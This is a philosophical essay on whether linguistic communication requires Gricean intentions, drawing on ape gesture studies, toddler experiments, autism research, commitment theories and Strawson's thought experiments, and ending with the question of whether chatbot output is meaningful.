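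Eating may have had more effect on bonobos' signalling. In Genty, Neumann and Zuberbühler (2015), *Bonobos modify communication signals according to recipient familiarity*, ten bonobos asked for a banana and received all of it, half of it, or some corn. None signalled again after getting the whole banana. All ten immediately ate the half, and only three signalled in the next 30 seconds. The bonobos tended to repeat their first signal more after receiving corn than after receiving half a banana, the opposite of what the orangutans did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

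The evidence for the charades pattern comes mainly from six orangutans, but chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos all stopped asking once they had what they had asked for. When the bonobos received corn, half of them ate it, but only after trying again to get the banana, which also suggests that they wanted the banana in particular.

### Pointing for someone who doesn't know

An ape that wants a banana could try different gestures on its keeper without considering what the keeper thinks or knows. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether bonobos take account of what a person knows. Three male bonobos watched an experimenter hide food under one of several cups while a human partner sat opposite, behind a barrier. In some trials the partner could see the hiding place through a window in the barrier, and in others there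 was no window. The experimenter then removed the barrier, and for ten seconds the partner looked at the cups and asked aloud where the food was, whether or not he had seen it hidden.

Each bonobo completed 24 trials of each kind. The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when their partner had not seen where the food was. The odds of pointing for a knowledgeable partner were 0.29 times the odds for an ignorant one (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67), so a bonobo that pointed in half of the trials with an ignorant partner would point in about 22% of the trials with a knowledgeable one. One of the three, Nyota, also took part in a control experiment and pointed less when nobody was there, so his pointing was probably not just an attempt to reach the food.

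The study tested only three bonobos. Michigan Public (2025) quotes Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, as saying that "at least two of three" showed the effect. She still considers the study a valuable contribution.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests that the bonobos had simply learned when pointing gets them food. During training, a partner who had seen the food being hidden always revealed it, so pointing made no difference. But if the partner was ignorant and the bonobo didn't point, the partner had to guess, and the bonobo got food only a third of the time. ΔP, which measures how much an action contributes to an outcome, was therefore about 2/3 for accurate pointing with an ignorant partner and about 0 with a knowledgeable one. A bonobo could learn when to point by reacting to the window in the barrier, without any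 idea of what the partner knew.

Townrow and Krupenye found no evidence that the bonobos learned during the experiment, which counts against the idea that they picked up the rule from the test trials. But Tauzin also suggests that they may have arrived with a general habit of pointing for people and learned in training when they didn't need to point. A new task, in which earlier rewards couldn't guide them, would be a better test. Tauzin reports that in such tasks both apes and human infants adjusted how they pointed, but only the infants did so in a way that gave an ignorant person more relevant information.

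Townrow and Krupenye leave open whether the bonobos wanted to change what their partner knew or only what he did. Even wanting to change what he knew would not amount to Grice's intention, since one can want someone to know where some food is without wanting him to recognise that one wants this.

### Misunderstood, but holding the toy

In all of these ape experiments, being understood and getting the food went together. Shwe and Markman separated the two in a 1997 experiment with two-and-a-half-year-olds. A child asked an adult for a toy. The adult either showed that she had understood or said she thought the child wanted something else, and she either handed over the toy or didn't. Even when they got the toy, the children clarified their requests more if the adult had misunderstood them than if she had understood. A child who wanted only the toy would have had no reason to say more after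 getting it.

Grosse and colleagues found something similar in 2010 with toddlers as young as 18 months. When an adult misunderstood what the toddlers were asking for but happened to hand over the right object, they still tried to correct the misunderstanding.

If these children had cared about being understood only as a means to getting the toy, they should have stopped caring once they had it, just as the man in the café stops trying to catch the waiter's eye when a friend hands him some juice. The results therefore suggest that being understood was an end in itself for them.

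There are less demanding explanations. A child who hears "You want the sock" may say "Ball!" because the adult's remark is wrong, as she might if the adult called a dog a cat. Or she may worry that an adult who thinks she wants the sock will take the ball back. She may also correct adults out of habit, because doing so usually gets her what she wants. These explanations are plausible for any one child on any one occasion, and excluding them all would take further experiments.

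Even so, these studies provide better evidence than any of the ape studies that some early requests involve a goal concerning the listener's state of mind. A toddler who wants the adult to know that she was asking for the ball has something close to the intention in Grice's second clause. But it doesn't follow that every toddler who says "ball" has this intention, or that younger children have it.

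### How could infants learn to talk?

Children communicate well before they are 18 months old, which creates a problem for Grice's account. *What is a communicative action?* presents the problem as four claims that can't all be true:

1. Infants of 11 or 12 months point things out to people and understand when people do this for them.
2. Pointing in this way, or understanding it, involves understanding communicative actions.
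3. A communicative action is one done with the kind of intention Grice described.
4. Pointing helps children to develop sophisticated abilities, including the ability to understand other minds.

If the first three claims are true, infants can think about other people's recognition of intentions before they begin to point, so pointing cannot help them acquire that ability. Butterfill would like to reject the third claim but notes that this requires another account of communicative action.

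Children learn to talk largely by communicating with people who already can. If communicating requires sophisticated thoughts about thoughts, children must have such thoughts before they have a language, or they could not learn one this way.

Sperber's analysis shows how sophisticated the thoughts may have to be. Suppose Mary tells Peter that some berries are edible by picking them in a showy way. *Metarepresenting in communication* (Mussavifard 2023) explains that Peter fully grasps what she is doing only if he represents that Mary intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that the berries are edible. That thought has four layers of mental states. Moore's *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development* cites a study in which 10- and 11-year-olds kept track of three such layers slightly better than chance, and of four no better than chance. If understanding Mary's gesture required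 four layers, most children could not reliably understand it until after primary school.

Sperber and Wilson reply that people have an innate mental mechanism that makes this kind of processing easy. Moore objects that this only stipulates that evolution solved the problem, without explaining how. Other Griceans cite experiments suggesting that infants do understand false beliefs. For example, 15-month-olds looked longer when someone reached for a toy where it actually was, even though she had reason to believe it was elsewhere. But other laboratories have failed to reproduce several of these results. Even if the results are correct, representing one false belief is much simpler than representing four layers.

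### Two simple intentions

Moore replies that people can satisfy Grice's analysis with much simpler thoughts. For example, a forager living before anybody had a language might find a patch of ground with tubers under it while somebody else is carrying the digging stick. He may not be looking if she only points at the ground, and if she only jumps up and down, he will look at her but won't know what she wants. So she catches his eye and then points.

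Moore calls these two actions an *act of address* and the *production of a sign*. Each has its own intention:

1. He is to attend and respond to her gesture.
2. He is to look at the ground by her feet.

The forager acts on the intention in Grice's first clause by pointing. According to Moore, she also satisfies the second clause by making sure that he sees her pointing, because somebody who deliberately draws attention to what she is doing intends others to know about it. She doesn't have to think about his beliefs, since she wants him to look at something, and she doesn't have to represent her own intentions, because having them is enough. Making this request therefore requires no metarepresentation. He has to represent both of her intentions to understand it, but he can do this one at a time.

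Moore also replaces Grice's original third clause with the condition that the speaker isn't trying to deceive the hearer about the other two. An honest speaker meets this condition without thinking about it.

Moore calls such acts *minimally Gricean*. If one-year-olds can perform them, children can communicate first and later use language to develop more complicated thoughts. A child who has learned to say "Peter saw the dog" and "Mary saw that..." can combine them into "Mary saw that Peter saw the dog", and the sentence may help her think something she couldn't have thought before. Communication would then help produce the abilities that other Griceans say it requires.

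The account also predicts that someone who understands what both acts are for will try harder to get attention if nobody saw her gesture, and will change the gesture if somebody saw it but misunderstood. The orangutans' new gestures after receiving leeks fit the second prediction. The bonobos that Genty and colleagues studied partly fit the first. They made a median of 10 silent signals when the person was facing them and 3 when he had turned his back, but they did not make significantly more noise when he couldn't see them. Learning from reward could produce either pattern, so neither shows that apes have these two intentions.

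Battich (2018), in *Are Non-Human Primates Gricean?*, argues that Moore's account is unstable. Suppose Ben keeps hitting Ayesha. She looks him in the eye and then moves to where he can't reach her. She has got his attention and then acted to affect his behaviour, but she hasn't communicated anything by moving away. Battich argues that to exclude this case, Moore must require Ayesha to intend that Ben attend to her action *and thereby recognise* what she intends him to do. But this again puts one intention inside another, which Moore wanted to avoid.

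Moore replies that Ayesha's escape works whether or not Ben is paying attention, while the forager's pointing works only if the other person sees it and responds. The forager catches his eye for that reason, so means-end reasoning connects this act to her pointing. She can reason this way without thinking about what he thinks she intends.

However, this reply makes Moore's account less like Grice's. The forager intends the other person to respond to her gesture, and she will succeed if he works out what she wants, but it doesn't follow that she intends him to do so. She may have no idea how her gesture produces its effect. Moore holds that she intends him to recognise her intention, but that description attributes to her a thought that his account was supposed to make unnecessary. If we drop the description, she still has an end, a means, and some sense that the means has to be seen, which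 is what the goal claim requires.

Battich also objects that the hearer may not recognise any goal. If the man with the stick looks at the ground simply because people usually look where others point, he has only responded to a code. Moore answers that apes sometimes make inferences about goals. For instance, when a chimpanzee made an ambiguous begging gesture, others that knew which tool it needed passed it that tool. This is better evidence than a fixed response would be, though it doesn't show whether the begging chimpanzee intended the others to make the inference.

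The dispute over the word "Gricean" matters because the recognition claim is easier to defend the less it requires. On Moore's reading, the claim may well be true of one-year-olds. But then the fact that someone communicates would no longer show that they can represent other people's thoughts about intentions.

Mussavifard thinks infants may be able to recognise communication without working out anyone's intention to communicate. From early on, they seem to be sensitive to eye contact, the special tone adults use with babies, and people who respond to what they do. An infant could learn from these signals that someone is addressing it, and would then only have to work out the message.

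Mussavifard cites an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult look pleased at one object and displeased at another. In one condition, she first used signals such as eye contact. When a second adult then asked for one of the objects, infants in that condition tended to hand over the one that had pleased the first adult. They apparently took the first adult to have shown them something about the object, not just about her own tastes. This suggests that they paid less attention to her state of mind than to what she conveyed about the world, although they might still have recognised that she intended to convey it.

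### Where will Sally look?

The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin argued in 2003 that some autistic people are counterexamples to theories like Grice's, which require speakers to have thoughts about thoughts. These people seem to have great difficulty understanding what a belief is, yet they speak a language and others understand them. If that is right, people can speak meaningfully without the intentions Grice's theory requires.

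The evidence came largely from false-belief tests. In the best-known version, published by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith in 1985, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. Of 27 typically developing children, averaging about four and a half years old, 23 correctly pointed to the basket, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did so, although they had higher verbal ability on average than the children with Down's syndrome. The other 16 pointed to where the marble really was.

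The psychologist Francesca Happé later found that autistic children reached an even chance of passing such tests at the verbal level of an average nine-year-old, while other children reached it at the level of about a four-year-old. Many autistic children who failed could therefore talk quite well, beyond a toddler's use of a handful of words to get things.

Many autistic people pass false-belief tests, but Glüer and Pagin's argument doesn't require most autistic people to lack the relevant thoughts, since a single speaker who lacked them would be a counterexample. However, failing a false-belief test is now much weaker evidence that a speaker lacks them than it seemed at the time. To pass, a child also has to follow and remember a story, understand the question and resist pointing to where the marble actually is. Deaf children whose parents don't sign fluently also tend to pass late, so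 the result depends partly on a child's experience of conversation. In a 2019 review, Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued that studies had often failed to reproduce the difference between autistic and non-autistic people, and that tests supposed to measure an understanding of other minds correlated poorly with each other.

A Gricean can also point out that Grice's second clause concerns the recognition of an *intention*. A child who doesn't know where Sally will look may still know that his father is trying to open a jar, and want his father to see that he is asking for a biscuit. This reply works well for requests but less well for statements. On Grice's account, a boy who tells his father that the train is late intends him to believe something, so the boy seems to need the concept of belief. Moore's answer for pointing, that the child need only intend to draw someone's attention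 to something, is harder to apply here because nobody can see or attend to a train that hasn't arrived.

Another Gricean reply appeals to the kinds of conversation that many autistic people find difficult. Happé reported in 1993 that autistic people who failed false-belief tests could understand similes but had trouble with metaphors and irony, where what a speaker means differs from what the words mean. That would make sense if understanding speaker meaning depended on recognising intentions. But Courtenay Norbury later found that children's knowledge of word meanings predicted their understanding of metaphors better than their performance on false-belief tests did. Even if Happé's explanation is correct, it supports Glüer and Pagin as much as Grice, because it suggests that people can use and understand literal sentences without the ability that irony requires.

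A Gricean could argue that autistic speakers must have the right intentions, since they speak, but this relies on the recognition claim, which Glüer and Pagin question. Their remaining argument is a challenge to give another reason for thinking that all speakers have these intentions. The false-belief tests don't settle whether all speakers have them.

Autistic speech seems to pose no such problem for the goal claim. A boy who asks for a biscuit wants a biscuit, whether or not he can predict where Sally will look. The hardest case is *echolalia*, which may look purposeless because the child repeats what somebody has just said, answering "Do you want a biscuit?" with "Do you want a biscuit?" In a 1981 study of four autistic children, Barry Prizant and Judith Duchan found that many echoes served a purpose, such as taking a turn in the conversation, asking for something or saying yes, while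 some seemed to have none. The echoes without a purpose would refute the goal claim only if they also communicated something, and a child who repeats a sentence without any purpose may not be communicating.

### Telling a misunderstanding from a refusal

The best evidence for the goal claim is that some signallers stop when they get what they asked for. Apes do this with gestures, which shows that communicating for an end doesn't depend on language. The toddlers are more relevant to the claim because they use words. They also seem to have at least two ends, getting the toy and being understood. But studies of either group can't show that *every* act of linguistic communication serves an end, because the experimenters chose situations in which the signaller would want something.

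The evidence supports the recognition claim less strongly. Toddlers correct a misunderstanding even while holding the toy, which suggests that something like Grice's intention appears early and so fits the claim. But one-year-olds point things out before there is good evidence that they can think about other people's recognition of their intentions, and Moore can count them as communicating only by requiring much less than Grice did. The autistic speakers would be a stronger counterexample because they use full sentences, but the tests don't establish that they lack the thoughts in question.

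Children who talk but respond to misunderstanding and refusal in the same way would be useful evidence. If a child asks for a ball and expects to get it by having her intention recognised, she should clarify her request when the adult thinks she wants a sock. If the adult has understood but refuses, clarifying is pointless, and she should plead, sulk or ask someone else. A child who just repeated "ball" in both cases would still have an end and a word for reaching it, but there would be little reason to think she was trying to get her intention recognised.

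## Conventions and commitments in place of intentions

The experiments with toys and the false-belief tests both investigate the speaker's mind. Some philosophers look instead at what other people are entitled to expect of a speaker once she has spoken. When someone asks a question, a reply is due whether or not she wants one. Perhaps all speech acts work this way. Asserting or promising something would then be a move in a shared practice, and its consequences would bind the speaker whatever she had in mind.

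### A promise to do the dishes

Bart Geurts, a philosopher of language, proposed in 2019 that people communicate by sharing commitments. A commitment, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, is a relation between two people and a proposition. In one of Geurts's examples, Barney promises Betty that he will do the dishes:

1. Barney becomes committed to Betty to act consistently with the proposition that he will do the dishes. He shouldn't arrange to be out until morning, for instance.
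2. If Betty accepts, she is entitled to act on that proposition, perhaps by going to bed and leaving the plates in the sink.
3. By accepting, Betty also becomes committed to it, so she shouldn't wash up herself.
4. If Barney accepts *her* commitment, he becomes committed to the proposition that he is committed to doing the dishes, and so on.

Step 4 produces a stack of commitments, much like the stack of thoughts about thoughts in what Schiffer called mutual knowledge, a close relative of common knowledge. None of the steps refers to what Barney or Betty believes or wants. Barney is committed even if he never intended to wash a plate, and people can take on commitments without knowing it.

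Statements work similarly. If Barney says the dishes are clean, he shouldn't then start washing them. Geurts can also treat saying "check" at poker as an ordinary speech act, whereas Griceans usually have to classify it as something other than communication.

Geurts even reworks Grice's account of hints. Suppose Betty asks whether Barney is coming to the cinema, and he says "I have to work". On Grice's account, she infers that he isn't coming by working out what he must think if his answer is to be relevant. Geurts replaces what Barney must think with what he must be committed to, and Betty reaches the same conclusion. Goals still appear in this version, since one step is that Barney is committed to the goal of getting that conclusion into the common ground. But someone can be committed to a goal without having it as an end. Barney's promise about the dishes, for example, still commits him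 an hour later, even if he has forgotten it.

The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed a more ambitious account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes people in conversation as keeping score of what each of them is committed and entitled to. Somebody who asserts something takes on a commitment, allows others to rely on it, and owes them a reason if they challenge it. A sentence's meaning depends on its place in this practice, including what follows from it and what it rules out. For example, part of the meaning of "New York is east of Pittsburgh" is that Pittsburgh is west of New York.

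When Barney says "I'll do the dishes", Betty adds to his score commitments to doing the dishes and to whatever follows from that, such as there being clean plates in the morning. If he adds that he is leaving now and won't be back until tomorrow night, she can point out that he can't do both. If the plates are still dirty at breakfast, she can demand a reason, and if he has none, she may stop relying on what he says.

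Suppose Barney washes the plates but leaves the pans, because he has never counted pans as dishes. Betty had inferred that the pans would be clean. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that Brandom's account makes meaning depend on too much. If a sentence's meaning depends on all the inferences people draw from it, then Barney and Betty don't mean the same thing by "dishes", and hardly any two people speak the same language. It is also unclear how Betty could work out what Barney had committed himself to unless she already knew what his words meant.

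These problems are serious for anyone who wants to explain meaning in terms of commitments, but less so for the view that, in a language whose words already have meanings, promising and asserting *consist* in taking on commitments. That view is enough to threaten the recognition claim, because it would allow Barney to promise something without intending Betty to recognise any intention of his.

### Whether a parrot can owe anybody anything

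An obvious objection is that only an agent with intentions can take on a commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, when Barney tells Betty "I'll feed the cat", it becomes common ground both that he has undertaken a commitment and that he has expressed his intention to feed the cat. Something that never had any intentions could hardly express one.

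In *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, Brendan de Kenessey ties promising even more closely to agency. He argues that to promise is to make a proposal while deciding with someone what to do. On this view, when Barney promises Betty that he will do the dishes, he proposes that they decide that he will do them, so he must be able to take part in making plans.

A defender of commitments can reply that other people assign responsibility and don't always ask what the speaker intended. Brandom's example is the "queen's shilling". In eighteenth-century England, a man who accepted this coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted, and recruiters sometimes gave it to men too drunk to know what they were taking. The army held these men to their enlistment even though they hadn't intended to join.

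This reply succeeds against the view that every commitment requires an intention to commit oneself, but it doesn't show that something with no intentions at all could have commitments. Suppose a parrot says "I'll do the dishes". Betty could add this to the parrot's score, but there would be no point, because the parrot can't act on what it said, offer an excuse, or be more careful about what it says next time. The recruit can do all of these things once he is sober. So holding someone to a commitment seems to make sense only if they can take it into account when they act, which is close to what the capacity claim requires.

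Babies and companies are only apparent exceptions, because a guardian or a manager has to meet their obligations. For example, a baby can owe tax on an inherited house, and a bank's form letter can bind the bank. Similarly, passengers blame the railway if a departures board shows the wrong time. Whatever produced the words in these cases needs no intentions, but only because people who have intentions are responsible for them. This is similar to the origin claim, except that the people responsible for an utterance need not have designed whatever produced it.

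Those who keep the score must be agents too. Betty relies on Barney's promise when she plans her evening, and Geurts thinks commitments exist to help people coordinate their actions. A community whose members pursued no ends would have no use for commitments.

Griceans also object that Geurts's criticism of them relies on too narrow a notion of intentional action and therefore attacks a straw man (Green 2019, *Think twice before paving illocutionary paradise*). If Barney says "Sure" without looking up from his book, he has answered Betty intentionally even though he has not planned anything. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, treats communicative intentions as products of practical reasoning. Commitments do leave that reasoning out. They explain what Barney owes Betty, but not why he said "I'll do the dishes" when he could have said "Leave them until tomorrow".

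The commitment account seems most attractive as an explanation of how young children communicate. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, welcome Geurts's paper because it addresses the puzzle of how children could start communicating if Grice was right. Parents often treat "Me do it!" as a commitment before the child understands much about commitments. A child might learn to make commitments partly because adults hold her to them. She could then start communicating without the intentions Grice requires, though she would still need to want to do things herself.

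### What the next person says

Betty's reply can affect what Barney has done. If he says "I could do the dishes" and she says "Oh, thanks!", her reply turns an idle remark into an offer that she has accepted. He can still say "I only meant that I could", but if he says nothing, he will probably have to do them.

Arundale's (2008) criticism of Grice, in *Against (Gricean) intentions at the heart of human interaction*, draws on the idea that conversation works like this more generally. An older theory held that a speaker encodes a meaning in words and the hearer decodes it. Griceans object that words alone don't determine what a speaker means, and say that the hearer must recognise her intention. Arundale replies that both theories still place a complete meaning in one person's head and count communication as successful when the other person recovers it. He thinks both describe ordinary conversation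 badly, and he develops an alternative from empirical research on how people talk.

Arundale proposes instead that people work out together what an utterance counts as, and that each turn can confirm or change how they understand the previous one. If Betty asks "Is there any soup left?" and Barney says "Sorry, I'll buy some more", he has treated her question as a complaint. She can accept this ("You'd better") or reject it ("No, I was just wondering"). If she accepts it, her question then counts as a complaint for both of them, even if she was only curious when she asked.

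This seems right about much conversation, and it fits the dinner guest who finds out what she thinks of a film by finishing her sentence. But when Betty says "No, I was just wondering", she is telling Barney what her intention was, and he would normally accept her correction. People themselves treat intentions as relevant when a conversation goes wrong. Arundale also denies only that intentions and their recognition lie at the *heart* of human interaction. The goal claim holds for both speakers, since Betty asked in order to find out about the soup and Barney apologised to placate her.

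### People who can't help speaking

Galen Strawson goes further in *Language without communication intention* (2018) and imagines people who never choose to speak. He wrote the paper in 1981 and revised it in 1986. His father, P. F. Strawson, who invented the case of the damp house, took the opposite view.

Strawson calls these people the As. Sentences of eighteenth-century English occur to them, much as thoughts occur to us, and from time to time they say these sentences aloud. They have no control over this. Other As hear the sounds and automatically understand them, as we do when someone speaks our language. For example, one A comes in and says "There are mushrooms at the foot of the hill", and another takes a basket and comes back with it full. The As never lie, because what they say simply expresses what they believe. Their children learn the language by hearing sounds alongside the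 things the sounds are about.

Strawson accepts that the As don't communicate in the full sense, which he agrees requires communicative intentions. But he says they communicate in a "narrow" sense that has three conditions:

- They regularly get true information from each other's sounds.
- They get it because they take the sounds to be sentences that they understand.
- Speaker and hearer take the sounds to mean the same thing.

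He concludes that the As have a real language.

According to Strawson, the As need *semantic attitudes*, which are dispositions to take sounds or marks as words and sentences that one understands. If a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French listen to the news in French, they hear the same sounds, but the Frenchman can't help hearing them as saying something.

To show that such attitudes are necessary, Strawson describes the Bs, who make the same noises and movements as the As but have no experiences. When one of them falls into the river, another emits "Jack is drowning down by Two-Plank Bridge", and others run there and pull him out. Strawson denies that "Jack" refers to Jack here, because nobody understands the word. He thinks that adding an audience that understood the noises would not help, because there must be understanding somewhere behind the *production* of the sounds. A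 star whose radio emissions happened to spell out *King Lear* in Morse code would not be saying anything about a king.

Strawson therefore drops intentions from his account of language but keeps consciousness. He takes it as obvious that beings without experiences understand nothing, and does little to persuade anyone who doubts it. Millikan, for instance, explains the meaning of words by the history of their successful use, without appealing to consciousness.

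The mushroom gatherers are counterexamples to the recognition claim and the goal claim if narrow communication counts as linguistic communication. But they satisfy the capacity claim, since someone who fetches a basket to collect mushrooms has an end and has chosen a means to it.

In a note, Strawson describes a version without any intentional action. These As think in sixteenth-century Dutch and stand in a circle on a hilltop, watching people build the Tower of Babel on the plain below. Each sees only part of the plain and learns about the rest from what the others involuntarily call out. One sees an ox-cart disappear to the left, then hears its neighbour on that side call out that a cart has arrived. If these watchers are communicating in language, the capacity claim is false, and so is the origin claim, because Strawson allows that such creatures could have come into existence by chance.

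However, the watchers never do anything that shows they understand each other. Strawson only stipulates that they do understand, which he considers legitimate because he is asking only what is logically possible. He also finds it plausible that natural selection would always produce communicative intentions in creatures that experience themselves as understanding language. This example is therefore no evidence that any real speaker could lack such intentions.

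P. F. Strawson had already warned against this kind of argument in a 1969 lecture. We can describe someone who expresses a belief without addressing anybody, but he thought it would be "a kind of bogus arithmetic of concepts" to infer that expressing a belief is the more basic notion and that speakers merely add an audience to it. His son answers that anyone who thinks the As lack something essential should say what it is.

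The As are not responsible for what they say. If an A says that there are mushrooms where there are none, its neighbours may trust it less, but they can't reasonably blame it. It could not have kept quiet, and it can't take the remark back or give its reasons when someone objects. The As inform each other, but on Brandom's account they don't seem to assert anything. They also have no questions or commands, and Strawson concedes that understanding these requires the notion of a communicative intention. The woman outside the shop could not ask an A whether the shop was open. At best, she might blurt out "I wonder whether the shop is open", and this might cause a passing A to say "It is closed".

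The British philosopher Michael Dummett also rejected Grice's analysis. He thought philosophers should explain thought through language, rather than language through the thoughts and intentions of speakers. But he would hardly have accepted the As as speakers, since he insisted in a 1978 lecture, "What Do I Know When I Know a Language?", that speech is a rational activity of beings who have intentions and purposes.

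These two views are compatible. If someone at dinner mentions that there are mushrooms at the foot of the hill, the others may wonder whether she is suggesting a walk or trying to change the subject. They can wonder about this only if they already know what her sentence means, so her purpose doesn't give it that meaning. But Dummett thought a theory that ignored such purposes would leave out what kind of activity speaking is. We can ask what caused an A to emit a sentence about mushrooms, but not what purpose it had in doing so. Dummett's view therefore supports the capacity claim and probably something like the goal claim, but not the recognition claim.

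### Which "racket"?

Una Stojnić separates meaning from intention while still accounting for ordinary speakers. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, someone writes "He noticed a weird racket in the closet." English has two words spelled "racket." The one for sports equipment comes, through the names of games, from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. Middle English speakers coined the one for a noise to imitate the sound. The philosopher David Kaplan held that the writer's intention determines which of the two words the sentence contains.

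On Stojnić's account, which word a speaker has used depends on how her language system produced it. When she wants to express a concept, the concept activates the matching entry in her mental vocabulary and, more weakly, the entries for related things. The most active entry controls what she says. She has that entry because she heard other people use the word, and they learned it from others, in a chain back to whoever coined it. Two people use the same word if their entries go back to the same coining.

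Speakers sometimes retrieve the wrong word from memory and say something they didn't intend. A quiz contestant who means to talk about cats but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" has said something false and loses the point. Her intention to talk about cats doesn't change what "rats" means, even on that occasion.

Stone and Stojnić extend this to names and pronouns. A friend draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to give them the opposite names. They claim that Ted is still the rooster. For pronouns, they discuss the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this odd and think the speaker has called Reagan "her", although it would make sense for Bush to worship Thatcher. Even after the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, they still feel that she made a mistake.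 Stone and Stojnić infer that a rule of English links the pronoun to the object of the first clause, and that the speaker's intention can't override it.

The example is good evidence that listeners don't simply choose the most sensible interpretation. But stressing "her" makes the sentence acceptable, so the speaker can still refer to Thatcher that way. A Gricean can also accept that grammar limits what speakers can reasonably expect hearers to recognise, just as ordinary usage limits what Humpty Dumpty can mean by "glory".

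Devitt takes a position in between, on which reference depends on the speaker's thoughts but doesn't require an intention to refer. He thinks a name or pronoun refers to whatever the speaker has in mind, meaning the object of the thought that caused her to use the term. He objects that appealing to an intention to refer only moves the problem, because we would then have to explain why the intention is about this person and not another.

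### The doctor and the nurse

The two hospital cases test whether what an instruction means depends on what the speaker had in mind. Dr X texted the wrong person in one case and trusted a stopped watch in the other, and in neither did he intend the instruction that the nurse followed. According to Stone and Stojnić, the nurse who received the text would be wrong to believe that Dr X *meant* that she should do the test, but right to believe that the sentence he sent her expressed this. They argue that it would be bizarre to tell her that she had only imagined that the message meant anything. They therefore reject the claim that utterances need communicative intentions to be meaningful, which is the second of their three conflicting statements about chatbots.

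The nurse's defence depends on what the words meant, because this helps to settle who is to blame. Gauker (2026) would probably find this significant, since he argues that we don't need to analyse the concept of meaning, and at most need to explain what people do with talk of meaning in conversation. For example, the nurse uses "That's what you told me to do" to hold Dr X responsible for his words. On a commitment account, he is responsible for them whether or not he meant them for her.

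But Dr X did intend something in both cases. He typed the message to remind his child about a test, and he said "she" to get Mary her medication. A Gricean can therefore say that his intentions were not fulfilled, and that the nurse was entitled to follow his words only because people usually mean what they say. The cases as Stone and Stojnić describe them can't rule out this reply, since Dr X and the rest of his community speak with intentions.

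We can remove Dr X's intention by supposing that his phone unlocks itself in his pocket and sends a suggested message, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". The nurse reads an English sentence with its usual meaning and does the test. She would have a good excuse for doing it, but if she learned how the message was sent, she would probably say that nobody had told her to do the test. So a sentence seems to keep its meaning when nobody intends anything by it, but it is much less clear that the sentence is still an instruction.

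The other speakers, who do have intentions, are harder to leave out of the explanation. Stone and Stojnić agree that a wave that happened to leave marks shaped like the word "Spain" on a beach would not have written a word, because the marks wouldn't have the right history. The phone's message has such a history, since people coined its words and used them for centuries, generally for some purpose. Stojnić denies that the intentions of those who coin a word determine what it refers to. If that is right, their intentions aren't needed to fix the reference, but it doesn't follow that words could have come into use among people who had no intentions at all.

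The intentions in that history also don't have to be the kind Grice described. Many philosophers have given up on explaining language through mental states and actions, and Keiser (2022), in *Language without information exchange*, blames this on the assumption that language is essentially for exchanging information. Keiser would base the explanation on something simpler, the use of an utterance to direct someone's attention. If the people who gave English its words were directing attention, they chose sounds as means to an end, even if they didn't intend to have their intentions recognised.

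The hospital cases therefore show that a sentence can mean something on an occasion without a matching intention, but not that sentences would mean anything if nobody had ever intended anything by them. Only the case of the As bears on that further claim, and the nurse's case won't persuade anyone who doubts that the As have a language.

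## Arguing from a language model's talk to its intentions

The As exist only in Strawson's paper, but language models are real and produce English sentences all day. Strawson could stipulate what goes on inside an A. Nobody can do that for a language model, so philosophers have to argue about it, and their positions are easiest to compare using the three statements that Stone and Stojnić found to be in conflict:

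1. Chatbot talk is meaningful.
2. Chatbots must have communicative intentions for their talk to be meaningful.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Any two of these rule out the third, and each of them has opponents.

The dispute goes back to a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagined two English speakers who send each other messages through an underwater cable while a highly intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus knows no English, but it learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually it replies to one of the speakers in place of the other. It manages small talk quite well, but when the speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot give a useful answer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with the things they refer to.

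Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Bender and Koller understood meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions. On that view, someone with access only to the expressions cannot learn what they mean.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply that speakers don't need to have observed what they talk about, or be able to pick it out. Cappelen and Dever have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can ask questions about them. This is a good answer to the demand that a speaker be able to recognise a bear. A present-day chatbot could probably also suggest something to do with the sticks, but neither point shows that it intends anything by its suggestion.

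### Bats and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first statement. Their first premise is that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if certain intentions lie behind them.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally assume she means that. If she did, her statement would be true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false. If it is false, her word stood for the animal even though no listener took it that way, and this seems to be because she intended it to.

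Stojnić can give a different reason why what Sita said was false. On her account, the entry in Sita's mental vocabulary that produced the word determines which word it was. Sita was thinking of the animal, so presumably the entry for the animal produced "bat". The two accounts differ only when the speaker's intention and the entry don't match, as with the quiz contestant who means cats but says "rats". She loses the point, which favours Stojnić's account.

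Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words need an intention even when they aren't ambiguous. Their example is "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English a boot is footwear, but in British English it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. They argue that sounds and letters mean nothing by themselves, and that any string of them could belong to infinitely many possible languages. So something has to determine which conventions apply when Sita speaks, and they think it is her intention. They add that among Canadians in Toronto she can't use "boot" to mean part of a car, for the same reason that Humpty Dumpty can't use "glory" to mean a knock-down argument.

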